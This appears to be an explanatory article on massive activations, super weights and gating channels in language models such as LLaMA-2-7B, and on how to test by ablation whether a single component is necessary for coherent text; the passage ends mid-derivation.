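# Single high-magnitude activation channels in language models: how to test whether one neuron is necessary for coherent generation

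## What is a high-magnitude channel, and which part of the model is "the neuron"?

A large language model represents text as long lists of numbers. In most models that researchers have examined, a handful of those numbers are thousands of times larger than the rest, and they appear in the same few places whatever the text is about. Setting a few of them to zero, or zeroing one particular weight that helps produce them, can make a fluent model output gibberish.

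Such results can suggest that one neuron with a very large value acts as a gate, and that the model can write coherent text only while this neuron is active. Two papers report findings close to this claim. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing a single weight, out of billions, can destroy a model's ability to generate text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single number entering an early block of the network controls whether the very large values appear.

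These findings concern different parts of the model, although together they may seem to show that a single component controls whether it can produce language. Yu and colleagues removed a weight and scored the text. Mao and colleagues changed an input value and measured the spike and the attention that followed, but did not score the text. Many researchers would not call either the weight or the input value a neuron. Anyone testing whether "the neuron" is necessary therefore has to say which part of the model they mean.

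### Inside the model

LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023, is the best worked example because several groups have traced the same spot in it. Newer families such as Qwen3 and Ministral 3 show the same kind of large values.

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one. In LLaMA-2-7B that vector has 4,096 numbers. Each of the 4,096 positions is a channel, and a channel keeps its index for every token and at every depth of the network. The vector then passes through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector, so that one layer turns x into

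x + u + y

where u is the output of the attention block and y the output of the feed-forward block. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because the blocks only add, a large number that one block puts into a channel stays there until a later block adds a number of about the same size with the opposite sign. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for each of 32,000 possible next tokens. One of them joins the text and the process starts again.

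Attention is the only place where one token's vector can affect another's. For each token, an attention head computes a vector called a query and compares it with vectors called keys, which belong to that token and the tokens before it. The first token can therefore draw only on itself, while every later token can also draw on the first. The softmax function turns the comparisons into shares that add up to one, and the head mixes a third set of vectors, the values, in proportion to those shares. Most of the large activations sit at the first token, but the scores for the next word come from the last token, so a large activation at the start of the text can influence a later word only through attention.

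The feed-forward block works on each token separately. In LLaMA-2-7B and most recent models it has a gated form:

y = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) )

Here h is a normalised copy of the token's vector. The matrices W_gate and W_up each turn the 4,096 numbers in h into a list of 11,008 numbers in a Llama model of this size. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and W_down maps the 11,008 products back to 4,096 channels.

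Each of those 11,008 products is the value of one hidden unit, which many researchers call a neuron. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes such a neuron by three weight vectors. The gate vector (a row of W_gate) and the input vector (a row of W_up) measure how far h points in each of their directions. The neuron multiplies its output vector (a column of W_down) by its value and adds the result to the residual stream. That value can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so a neuron can be active with a value below zero.

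Normalisation is the last piece. Before each block, LLaMA-2-7B rescales the token's vector with a step called RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation:

normalised x_i = g_i · x_i / √( (x_1² + x_2² + … + x_d²) / d )

Here d is the number of channels, and g_i is a learned weight for channel i. The square root measures the overall size of the vector, so dividing by it brings large and small vectors to a common scale. The block receives the rescaled copy, and the residual stream keeps its original values. "Channel 310" can therefore refer to a number in the stream or to the rescaled copy that enters a block, and an experimenter can alter either one without changing the other.

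### Massive activations, outlier features and attention sinks

Little in the theory of transformers suggested that some channels would hold enormous values. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Caples and Neuhaus note that, according to mathematical accounts of the transformer, no dimension of the residual stream should be more important than any other. They too use the word "neuron", but they mean a residual-stream channel, not a hidden unit.

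Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the largest values "massive activations" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. At one layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the four largest residual-stream magnitudes they report are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The largest is about 13,000 times the median of 0.2. They define an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median. They call this definition loose, and the fifth-largest value is a borderline case. It is 156.9, nearly 800 times the median, but they count at most four massive activations among roughly 40,000 values.

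All four lie in two channels, 1415 and 2533, and at two tokens: the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. A text with neither a full stop nor a line break has two massive activations instead of four. The largest value is 1.69 times the second, and the third is 1.68 times the fourth. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that the affected channels rise together and keep almost fixed ratios, so the larger pair probably belongs to one token and the smaller pair to the other. (The two papers have different lead authors, Mingjie Sun in 2024 and Shangwen Sun in 2026.) The later paper calls a token that carries such values a spike token.

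The values also barely depend on the text's topic. Over 100 sequences, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, or between 5 and 6 percent of the averages' magnitudes. The massive activations appear abruptly in the output of the second layer, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and shrink at the end. LLaMA-2-13B, the next size up, has them only at the first token, in channels 2100 and 4743. In Mixtral-8x7B the largest value reaches 7,100, and some ordinary words such as "and" and "of" also carry massive activations.

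The size of a channel's value depends on whether it is measured before or after RMSNorm. If a token's vector holds 2,622 and 1,547 in two channels and ordinary values in the other 4,094, its root mean square is about 48. RMSNorm divides every value by that number. Before the learned weights are applied, this leaves about 55 and 33 in the two large channels and shrinks an ordinary 0.2 to 0.004. The next block therefore receives a vector that is close to zero outside those two channels. Sun and colleagues (2026) prove that no value can exceed √d after this division, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096 channels. A normalised value could therefore pass the threshold of 100 only if a learned weight scaled it up.

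The number that Mao and colleagues study is therefore a different kind of high-magnitude value. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a smaller and later Llama model, the channel they call the gating channel averages about 8.8 in the normalised vector of a spike token. In the example they plot, every other channel stays below 2. The gating channel stands out, but it is far smaller than the massive activations of around 400 that the same model develops one step later.

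Outlier features, which earlier papers on model compression described, are a separate phenomenon. A massive activation is one number at one token and one channel, while an outlier feature is a whole channel that is fairly large at many tokens. To find outlier features, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a test from earlier work by Tim Dettmers and colleagues. A channel passes if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 in more than 25 percent of layers and at more than 6 percent of tokens, in more than 90 out of 100 sequences. They found 10 such channels in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

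Because of this lack of overlap, two experimenters could test different channels and both report a test of "the high-magnitude neuron". Suppose channel 2533 holds 2,557 at the first token of a 4,096-token text and 0.2 everywhere else. Its average magnitude is only about 0.8, so an experimenter who ranks channels by average could pass over it and pick an outlier feature instead. One who ranks them by maximum would pick channel 2533.

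An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Sun and colleagues (2026) count a head as having a sink when one position in the first half of the text receives more than 30 percent of that head's attention on average. Sinks and spikes tend to occur together. In LLaMA-2-7B, attention concentrates on the two spike tokens from the third layer on, immediately after the massive activations appear. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tokens with extreme activations and those with extreme attention match in 95 percent of cases. But sinks are defined by their share of attention and spikes by the size of a number in the residual stream, and Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models that kept their sinks with the massive activations largely gone. Tests therefore need to track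 sinks and spikes separately, and to measure whether the text makes sense separately from both.

### One chain, five candidates

In LLaMA-2-7B the findings of three papers fit together into a single chain, and each link has some claim to be "the neuron".

The chain begins at the input to the feed-forward block of the second layer. There Mao and colleagues identify channel 310 of the normalised vector h as the gating channel: when its value is large enough, the block's output contains massive activations. They also single out hidden units 7890 and 10411. The columns of W_down that belong to these two units have almost the same shape as the spike itself, with most of their weight on the same few channels. Yu and colleagues name one entry of W_down, at position [2533, 7890], as the model's super weight, their term for a weight whose removal ruins the text. That entry connects hidden unit 7890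 to residual channel 2533, which is one of the two channels where Sun and colleagues (2024) found the massive activations. For a single token, writing z for the value of a hidden unit, the arithmetic is

new x_2533 = old x_2533 + W_down[2533, 7890] · z_7890 + W_down[2533, 10411] · z_10411 + 11,006 other terms

Channel 1415 has a sum of the same form with its own row of weights. An and colleagues independently traced the same path and found that unusually large weights in W_gate and W_up drive a few hidden units in this block to as much as a thousand times the average magnitude. Large weights in W_down then amplify them into channels 1415 and 2533. So even in this one model, the last steps of the chain pass through two hidden units and two channels, rather than one of each.

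All of these papers refer to the feed-forward block of the second layer, but the match is easy to miss because they number layers differently. Sun and colleagues (2024) count from one and place the first massive activations in layer 2. Yu and colleagues count from zero, as do Mao and colleagues, so they write layer 1 or block 1. Sun and colleagues (2026) count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, which gives 64 blocks, and report block 4.

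The super weight's two indices, 2533 and 7890, refer to different parts of the model. Yu and colleagues define the matrix so that the row is the residual channel and the column is the hidden unit, although one of their figure captions reverses this. The definition is correct because the residual stream has only 4,096 channels, so 7890 can only be a hidden unit. The number 2533 is ambiguous on its own. LLaMA-2-7B has a residual channel 2533, and every feed-forward block also has a hidden unit 2533, which has no special connection with the channel. "We ablated neuron 2533" could therefore describe two unrelated experiments (ablating means replacing a component's value with another, often zero).

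The table follows the chain from the input to the spike.

| Candidate for "the neuron" | Location in LLaMA-2-7B | What setting it to zero removes |
|---|---|---|
| Input channel | Channel 310 of the normalised vector entering the second layer's feed-forward block | The trigger for the spike. Channel 310 of the residual stream stays as it was |
| Hidden unit | Units 7890 and 10411 of that block | Everything the chosen unit adds, in all 4,096 channels. The other unit still contributes |
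| Weight | Row 2533, column 7890 of W_down | The link from unit 7890 to channel 2533, at every token. The unit's other 4,095 links remain |
| Residual channel | Channels 2533 and 1415 | The spikes in the chosen channel, together with its ordinary values at all other tokens |
| Single activation | The values in those channels at the first token, about 2,557 and −1,507 on average | The chosen value at that token. A spike at the first full stop or line break remains |

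These deletions differ considerably in scope. Zeroing the weight changes one parameter for every token of every text, whereas zeroing a single activation changes no parameters and applies to one token in one run of the model. A single activation is also the only candidate in the table that exists only while the model is processing text. The other four are permanent parts of the model.

Deleting one link may not eliminate the next one either. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight in Llama-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA-2-7B, the massive activation shrank by 75 percent. The remainder could come from other hidden units, which feed the same channel through other weights in the sum above.

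Some experiments delete a unit that falls between the rows of the table. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) uses "massive weights" to mean the whole rows of W_gate and W_up that belong to the hidden units with the largest values. Setting a row of W_gate to zero makes the gate's input zero, and SiLU(0) is zero, so the hidden unit is zero at every token. Deleting the top five massive weights therefore sets five hidden units to zero. In Llama-3-8B, this removes 40,960 individual weights, about 0.0005 percent of the model.

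These indices don't carry over to other models. The gating channel is 310 in LLaMA-2-7B and 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it is 1395, and its value has to be strongly negative to trigger the spike. Fine-tuning for chat, however, doesn't seem to change the locations. Yu and colleagues found the super weight of Llama-2-7B-chat at the same coordinates as in the original model.

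## What would it mean for one neuron to be necessary for coherent text?

The claim that a model needs one particular neuron to write coherently combines four claims: the neuron matters, it matters more than any comparable part of the model, its effect sets in at a threshold, and the changes in its value from one text to the next carry information that the model uses. A researcher can establish any one of these without establishing the other three. The same logic applies to a weight, a hidden unit, a channel or a single activation, so "component" can refer to any of them.

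One quantity helps to test all four. The researcher runs the model on the same texts twice, once untouched and once with the component held at a chosen value r, and subtracts:

effect(r) = mean loss with the component set to r − mean loss with the model untouched

The loss on a token, in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Yu and colleagues tested the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is". The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent, a loss of 0.21 nats. Without the super weight, the model's most likely token was "the" at 9.0 percent, so "cold" had a probability of at most 9.0 percent and a loss of at least 2.4 nats.

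The first claim holds if effect(r) is clearly above zero. This condition is easy to meet, because with enough text even a tiny effect becomes measurable.

Testing the second claim requires the same measurement on other components. Yu and colleagues found that removing the super weight alone raised the mean loss on one test set by 5.4 nats, while removing the 7,000 largest other weights in the model raised it by 0.07. This is good evidence that size doesn't make a weight important, but weaker evidence that the super weight is unique, because they chose the 7,000 by size and not for their place in the same layer or chain.

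Detecting a threshold requires measuring effect(r) at many values of r. Setting the component to zero gives only one point on that curve.

For the fourth claim, the researcher compares r = 0 with r = the component's average value. If zero ruins the text and the average leaves it intact, the model depends on the component's average value but not on its variation. This is a real possibility for massive activations, because their values barely depend on the input text.

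### Necessary, sufficient and jointly necessary

Suppose a lamp has two switches in series, so current must pass through both. Opening either one turns off the lamp, so each switch is necessary. Closing only one leaves the lamp off, so neither is sufficient.

If the switches are wired in parallel, current can take either path. Opening only one leaves the lamp lit, so someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. But opening both turns the lamp off, and closing either one turns it back on. Each switch is therefore sufficient to light the lamp and neither is necessary, but the pair is jointly necessary.

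*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) applies the same logic to language models. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Copying from a run on an altered prompt into a normal run shows which activations the model needs to keep its behaviour. Copying in the other direction shows which activations are enough to restore it. If the behaviour needs both of two components, the first method finds both and the second finds neither. If either component is enough, the results are reversed. Ablation works like the first method, so it can show that a component is necessary but gives no evidence that it is sufficient.

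Much of the chain that produces the spike in LLaMA-2-7B appears to be connected in series. If coherent text depends on that spike, several parts of the chain could each be necessary, so none would be uniquely necessary. Necessity also means little when the component is large. As *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out, the full model is technically both necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

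Philosophers call the parallel case overdetermination. On David Lewis's account of causation, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses a standard problem for this account. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still break if one rock were taken away, so its breaking depends on neither. Mueller argues that researchers who ablate one component at a time will miss redundant causes for the same reason. He concedes, however, that nobody had yet demonstrated such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that parallel contributions usually add up, so each one can still be detected.

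A year later, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, reported a case that comes close. They searched for "critical neurons", most of which were activations at the W_down step of feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, setting four of them to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.9 to about 1.6 million. Setting any single one to zero never raised perplexity above 18.5, so testing them one at a time would have missed all four. With any three at zero, it stayed below 25. The four are therefore jointly necessary, but any one of them is enough to keep the otherwise intact model working.

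Necessity can also hold for some texts and fail for others. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives a definition of the probability of necessity, an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation:

PN = P( Y would be false without X | X and Y are both true )

Here X would be the component having its usual value, and Y would be the model writing coherently. Among texts that the model normally continues coherently, PN is then the share on which it fails when the component no longer has that value. Researchers can run the model on each text twice, with and without the usual value, and count the texts on which it fails. In medicine, they can often only put bounds on PN, because they cannot observe the same patient both with and without an exposure.

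Deciding whether a neuron is necessary requires a cut-off, and current papers use different ones. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) measures the gap in log probability between a grammatical continuation and an ungrammatical one. A component counts as necessary if replacing its activation with the average brings that gap close to zero. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the whole next-token distribution moves. A group of hidden units counts as necessary if deleting it moves the distribution by at least 0.7 nats. The group counts as sufficient if deleting nearly all the other hidden units in the same layers moves the distribution by at most 0.2 nats.

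One of their groups consists of six hidden units, spread over six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Deleting the six produced a median divergence of 4.99, while deleting six random units changed most predictions very little. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top choice went from "essential" to "crucial". The group passes the test of necessity by a wide margin, but the model loses only the agreement between "an" and the next word. Necessity is always relative to a particular outcome, so the claim that one neuron is necessary for coherent text still needs a definition of coherent text.

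### How to measure coherence

Most ablation papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the mean loss, so the mean loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity. The figures in the first row below come from Yu and colleagues, and the rest come from Qin and colleagues. All were measured on Wikipedia text. The last column gives the loss of a model that assigns every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

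| Model and what the researchers removed | Perplexity | Mean loss in nats | Loss of a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, one weight | 5.67 → 1,211 | 1.74 → 7.10 | 10.4 (32,000 tokens) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 45 neurons | 7.40 → 101 | 2.00 → 4.62 | 11.9 (about 152,000) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 4 neurons | 17.74 → 1.58 × 10⁶ | 2.88 → 14.3 | 11.8 (about 128,000) |
| Gemma-7B, 3 neurons | 9.98 → 6.25 × 10²¹ | 2.30 → 50.2 | 12.5 (256,000) |

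Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size. Llama-7B without its super weight writes gibberish, but its perplexity stays well below that level, so it still predicts the next token better than uniform guessing. Part of the reason may be that it shifts probability towards very common tokens such as "the" and the comma.

The last two models have a higher loss than a uniform guess would, which means they are confidently wrong. Gemma-7B gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of around 10⁻²², so it must have put nearly all its probability on wrong tokens. Replacing its output with a uniform guess would cut the loss by almost 38 nats, even though a uniform guess uses no knowledge of language. Past that point, a higher perplexity reflects more extreme scores and is a poor measure of how much worse the text is. The "20 orders of magnitude"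 that Qin and colleagues report for Gemma-7B is a rise of 48 nats, about nine times the rise in Llama-7B, but the text from either model would be useless to a reader.

A more serious limitation is that loss doesn't measure how mistakes build up as the model writes. Researchers compute it on text that people wrote, so the model predicts each token from a correct beginning. When the model writes freely, it continues from its own output, and an early mistake can derail everything after it.

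Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, measured degenerate text in Llama models after pruning (deleting) part of the weights. They counted a text as degenerate if one repeated phrase made up a large share of it, at least 30 percent in their main experiments. Of two pruned versions of Llama-3.1-8B that were fine-tuned differently, the one with slightly better (lower) perplexity produced degenerate text more often. It had a perplexity of 21.69 and degenerated in 7.3 percent of cases, while the other had a perplexity of 23.12 and degenerated in only 0.57 percent.

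Multiple-choice tests have a related weakness, because the model usually only has to rank answers that someone else wrote. Random guessing also gets some answers right, and how many depends on the number of options. After Yu and colleagues removed the super weight, average accuracy over seven tasks fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent, only about six points above the 29 percent expected from guessing. Two of the tasks offer two options, four offer about four, and the seventh, LAMBADA, offers none and asks for the missing last word of a passage. LAMBADA is the only one of the seven where the model has to find the word by itself, and accuracy on it fell from 73.5 to 0.5 percent.

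The choice of measure can also change how much of the damage seems to be due to one component. Yu and colleagues removed the super weight and then manually restored the massive activation. This recovered about 42 percent of the lost quality as measured by average accuracy, but only about 10 percent as measured by next-token loss (perplexity fell from 1,211 to 721, or from 7.10 to 6.58 nats). The 42 percent is uncertain because, on two of the seven tasks, the reported accuracy after the repair equals the original to the second decimal, which may be a copying error.

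Benchmarks that require a written answer come closer to testing coherence. Qin and colleagues report scores of 0.0000 on seven benchmarks for three models of about 70 billion weights. On one of these, MMLU-Pro, they accepted only replies of the form "The answer is (X)", where X is one of up to ten letters. A model that had lost all its knowledge but could still write grammatically would have scored around 10 percent by guessing. The zeros therefore show that the models could no longer produce a well-formed reply. That is relevant evidence for a claim about coherent text, but it doesn't show that the models had lost their knowledge.

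Counting repetitions in the generated text is easy but detects only one kind of failure. With its critical neurons set to zero, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered every sample question with a string of backslashes, which a repetition count would flag. Under the same test, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct produced a jumble of Chinese characters, brackets and bits of code, which the count could miss.

Human or model judges can recognise both, but they may overlook rare failures. Lee and colleagues had a language model compare texts from two pruned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose outputs were degenerate 7.3 percent and 1.7 percent of the time. The judge preferred each version in 40.1 percent of pairs and called the rest ties. Most of the pairs probably contained no degenerate text, so the judge had few chances to see the difference.

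### A definition of collapse

Researchers should fix the cut-off for collapse before the first ablation, because it can change the result. Qin and colleagues call a tenfold rise in perplexity (2.3 nats of loss) catastrophic. By that standard, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has a set of 45 critical neurons. When they required a hundredfold rise, their search went through 1,000 neurons without finding a set that qualified. They settled on tenfold because the search succeeded at that level on all three models they compared, so their choice of cut-off depended partly on the results.

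The definition also has to compare the damaged model with the intact one under the same settings, because intact models get stuck too. In tests by Lee and colleagues, an unpruned Llama model fell into repetition in 26.6 percent of texts when it always chose the most likely next token, and in 5.9 percent when it sampled from the likely ones. Pruning raised the 26.6 percent rate to about 63 percent. Changing two tokens where a loop began lowered the unpruned model's rate from 26.6 to 10.8 percent, so some of these loops come from an unlucky choice of word rather than a lost ability.

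A workable rule is to say that an ablation causes collapse if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Mean loss on a large sample of held-out text rises by at least 2.3 nats per token.
2. On at least 200 varied prompts, the share of incoherent continuations is at least 50 percentage points higher than for the intact model, with the same prompts, length and sampling settings.

A continuation counts as incoherent if one repeated phrase fills more than 30 percent of it, or if a judge who doesn't know which model wrote it cannot follow it as language. The judge should also see some human-written passages and some with their words shuffled, to check that the judgements are reliable. The exact thresholds are conventions, and other researchers might reasonably choose stricter ones, so a paper should report effect(r) in nats as well as the verdict. If an ablation meets only the second condition, the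 model can no longer write coherent text but has largely kept its ability to predict human text, and a paper should report that result separately.

Removing the super weight from Llama-7B raises the loss by 5.4 nats, which easily meets the first condition. Setting three of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to zero raises the loss by at most 0.33 nats, far too little to meet it. Removing the 45 neurons from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct meets the condition by only 0.3 nats, so the verdict would depend on what the model writes.

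## How can one input value switch on a massive activation?

In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the value that seems to trigger the massive activations is only about 8.8, but the spike that follows is around 400. The jump happens because the feed-forward block passes its input through both W_gate and W_up, then multiplies the two results. Once the input is large, making it ten times larger therefore makes the output roughly a hundred times larger.

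### One hidden unit

A hidden unit with a single varying input x shows the effect. Suppose that W_gate and W_up both give x a weight of 2, and that the rest of the token's vector adds −4 to the gate:

y = SiLU(2x − 4) · 2x

| x | Gate input, 2x − 4 | After SiLU | 2x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −2.4 | −0.2 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 8 | 31 |
| 8.8 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 239 |
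| 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 35.2 | 1,098 |

Between x = 0.8 and x = 8.8, the input grows by a factor of 11 and the size of the output by a factor of about 750. The output changes smoothly. For large x it follows the parabola 4x² − 8x, so it keeps growing, whereas a switch would level off once on. The curve is easy to mistake for a switch on a plot that runs up to 239, because it looks flat until x passes 2 and then rises steeply. The point where the unit turns on depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. It is x = 6.1 if outputs above 100 count as "on", and x = 4.7 if outputs above 50 count.

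The output also depends on the −4, which stands for the total that the token's other channels add to the gate input and so differs from token to token. If they added −20 instead, an x of 8.8 would give a gate input of −2.4 and an output of only −3.5. A single large input is therefore enough only if the other channels don't offset too much of it.

SiLU also makes the unit respond strongly to only one sign of x. At x = −8.8 the gate input is −21.6, which SiLU maps to almost zero, so the output is also close to zero. Without SiLU, the block would multiply two negative numbers and get +380.

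W_down then multiplies the unit's value by each weight in the unit's column. A weight of 2 turns 239 into about 480 in the corresponding output channel, and a weight of 0.01 turns it into about 2. A column with a few large weights and thousands of tiny ones therefore produces the pattern of a massive activation, with a few enormous values and thousands of ordinary ones.

### The same calculation for a whole block

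Mao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They hold every input fixed except the value x of one channel i. As x grows towards infinity, the output of the whole block becomes

y = x² · (α_1 ω_1 + α_2 ω_2 + … + α_m ω_m) + o(x²)

Here m is the number of hidden units, ω_j is column j of W_down scaled to length one, and o(x²) stands for terms that grow more slowly than x². The coefficient of hidden unit j is

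α_j = W_gate[j, i] · W_up[j, i] · ‖W_down[:, j]‖ if W_gate[j, i] > 0, and α_j = 0 otherwise

where ‖W_down[:, j]‖ is the length of column j. (The theorem as printed has the index i where the colon should be, which would make this factor a single weight, but the proof has it right.)

When input channel i has a large positive value x, the gate input of unit j is about x · W_gate[j, i]. SiLU leaves this nearly unchanged if it is positive and brings it close to zero if it is negative. The unit multiplies the result by its up-projection, which is about x · W_up[j, i], so the product grows with x² in units with a positive gate weight. If x is very negative, the units with a negative gate weight respond instead, which is why the gating channel of Qwen2.5-1.5B works in the negative direction.

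The formula describes a limit that no real token reaches. Before the learned weights apply, RMSNorm caps each value at √d, which is only about 45 in LLaMA-3.2-1B (2,048 channels). At realistic values, the remaining terms still matter. In the one-unit example, α is 4 (for a column of length one), and at x = 8.8 the x² term alone gives 310, which is 29 percent more than the true 239.

The theorem also holds for every input channel of every gated block, so growth with x² does not set any one channel apart. To produce massive activations at a value like 8.8, a channel must have large coefficients on hidden units whose W_down columns have the same shape as the spike.

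### Channel 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B

To find such a channel, Mao and colleagues fed LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens, which ruled out any effect of meaning. In the example they plot, the first token is the Czech word "stejně". Its value in channel 894 is 8.807 when it enters the feed-forward block that produces the spike (the spike block). The other four tokens have values of 0.814, −0.763, 0.335 and 1.029 in that channel, and none of them develops massive activations. If an input of 8.8 produces about 400, the x² rule would give only about 5 for an input of 1.

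They then computed the coefficients α for all 2,048 input channels, which requires only the model's weights and no text. For each channel they measured how strongly its effect concentrates on a few of the 8,192 hidden units:

R(α) = log m + Σ p_j log p_j, with p_j = α_j² / (α_1² + … + α_m²)

R is 0 if the effect spreads evenly over all the units, and log 8192 = 9.011 if it goes through a single one. Channel 894 had the highest score, 9.009, while the average was 2.908. These scores mean that channel 894 acts through about one hidden unit, and an average channel through the equivalent of about 450. Channel 894's unit is number 1417, which accounts for 99.98 percent of the squared coefficients. In the limit of large x, the block's output differs in direction from that unit's column of W_down by a third of a degree.

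This is good evidence about where the effect of channel 894 goes, but weaker evidence that channel 894 alone controls the spike. That depends on how many input channels strongly affect unit 1417, and row 1417 of W_gate and of W_up could have large weights for several channels. R also ignores the overall size of the weights, so a channel with one tiny weight into one hidden unit and zeros elsewhere would get a perfect score without ever causing a spike.

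The second piece of evidence comes from testing the spike block by itself. Mao and colleagues filled all 2,048 inputs with random numbers from a Pareto distribution, which produces a few values far larger than the rest, and gave each number a random sign. The block produced massive activations when they swapped the largest value into channel 894, but not when they moved it to channel 0 or channel 1742 instead. With distributions that produce smaller extremes, the spike from channel 894 shrank from about 400 to about 40.

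The figure of 400 is hard to reconcile with the setup they describe. The largest of 2,048 raw draws from their most extreme distribution will usually exceed 1,000, and the x² rule would then give an output in the millions. They presumably rescaled the vectors first, and anyone repeating the test would need to know how.

The swap test shows that a large value in channel 894 is sufficient for a spike inside this block. Because the other inputs are random, the effect doesn't seem to need a particular combination of them. But the test doesn't show that channel 894 is necessary, since a large value in some third channel, or moderate values in twenty channels, might produce the same spike. Mao and colleagues conclude that no other channel has this effect, but the two controls they report leave 2,045 channels that the experiment didn't cover. They also ran the block in isolation, so the test has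 no bearing on whether the model can write coherently. (They did change channel 894 in real sentences, but the outcome they measured there was mainly the attention sink.)

### The gating channel in six models

Mao and colleagues looked for a gating channel in five more models. They first find the spike block, which they define as a feed-forward block whose largest output at the first token exceeds 100 and is more than 10 times the median. They then average the block's input over the random sequences, once for the first token and once for the second, and pick the channel where the two averages differ most:

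gating channel = the j with the largest |h_first(j) − h_second(j)|

The sign of the difference shows which way the channel has to move. The last column of the table lists the hidden units with the largest coefficients, provided their W_down columns closely match the real output. Blocks, channels and units are numbered from zero.

| Model | Gating channel | Sign | Spike block | Main hidden units |
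|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 894 | + | 1 | 1417 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 310 | + | 1 | 7890 and 10411 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 717 | + | 1 | 198 and 2427 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1395 | − | 1 | 3295, 3750 and 5601 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | − | 2 | 0 and 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 4626 | − | 4 | 1368 and 11696 |

The spike block comes early in every model, even in QwQ-32B, which has 64 layers. Only LLaMA-3.2-1B relies on a single hidden unit. The others rely on two or three units, whose columns have nearly the same shape.

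Some channel always has the largest difference, so the selection rule would identify a gating channel even in a model where the trigger is spread over fifty channels. A channel can also differ between the first and second token without causing the massive activation. In QwQ-32B, several of the channels with the largest differences already carried massive activations before the spike block, so Mao and colleagues chose the highest-ranked of the top ten that didn't. They report the swap test only for LLaMA-3.2-1B, so the evidence for the other five models is the token comparison and the weights. They also acknowledge that a few models behave more diffusely and that explaining them may require several channels.

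The evidence for the hidden units is stronger, because Oh and colleagues had found some of the same ones by a different method in 2024. They followed the token that marks the beginning of a text through the early layers of Llama-3-8B and saw the extreme values appear first among the hidden units of one feed-forward block, then in the residual stream. When they ranked the hidden units by their values at that token, the top two were 7890 and 10411 in LLaMA-2-7B, and 2427 and 198 in Llama-3-8B. Mao and colleagues list the first pair for LLaMA-2-7B and the second for DeepSeek's model, a fine-tuned member of the Llama 3 family.

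Which channel carries a massive activation seems to be an accident of training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) compares models that differ only in their random seed. In a model with 51 million weights, the largest activations appear in channel 207 with one seed and in channel 263 with another. Three versions of Pythia-410m, a small open model, have no top-three channel in common. In Pythia-410m, the top channels stop changing by about step 4,000 of 143,000. These are the channels where the spike appears, not the input channels that trigger it. Mao and colleagues leave open why a particular input channel becomes the gating channel.

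### A direction instead of a single channel

Sun and colleagues (2026) published a different explanation seven months earlier. They treat the trigger as a direction in the feed-forward block's input space, and that direction can involve many channels at once. They call the block a "directional quadratic amplifier".

They start by replacing SiLU(z) with z, on the grounds that SiLU barely changes the gate values of spike tokens. Output channel k then becomes a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which a matrix S_k can summarise:

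y_k ≈ hᵀ S_k h, where S_k is the symmetric part of Σ_j W_down[k, j] · w_gate,j · w_up,jᵀ

Here w_gate,j and w_up,j are row j of W_gate and of W_up. For most output channels S_k has no outstanding direction. For the channels with massive activations, one eigenvalue λ is far larger than all the others, so only the part of the input that lies along its eigenvector s has much effect. RMSNorm gives every input vector a length of √d (Sun and colleagues move the learned weights into the matrices), so the output is

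y_k ≈ λ · (s · h)² = λ · d · cos²(s, h)

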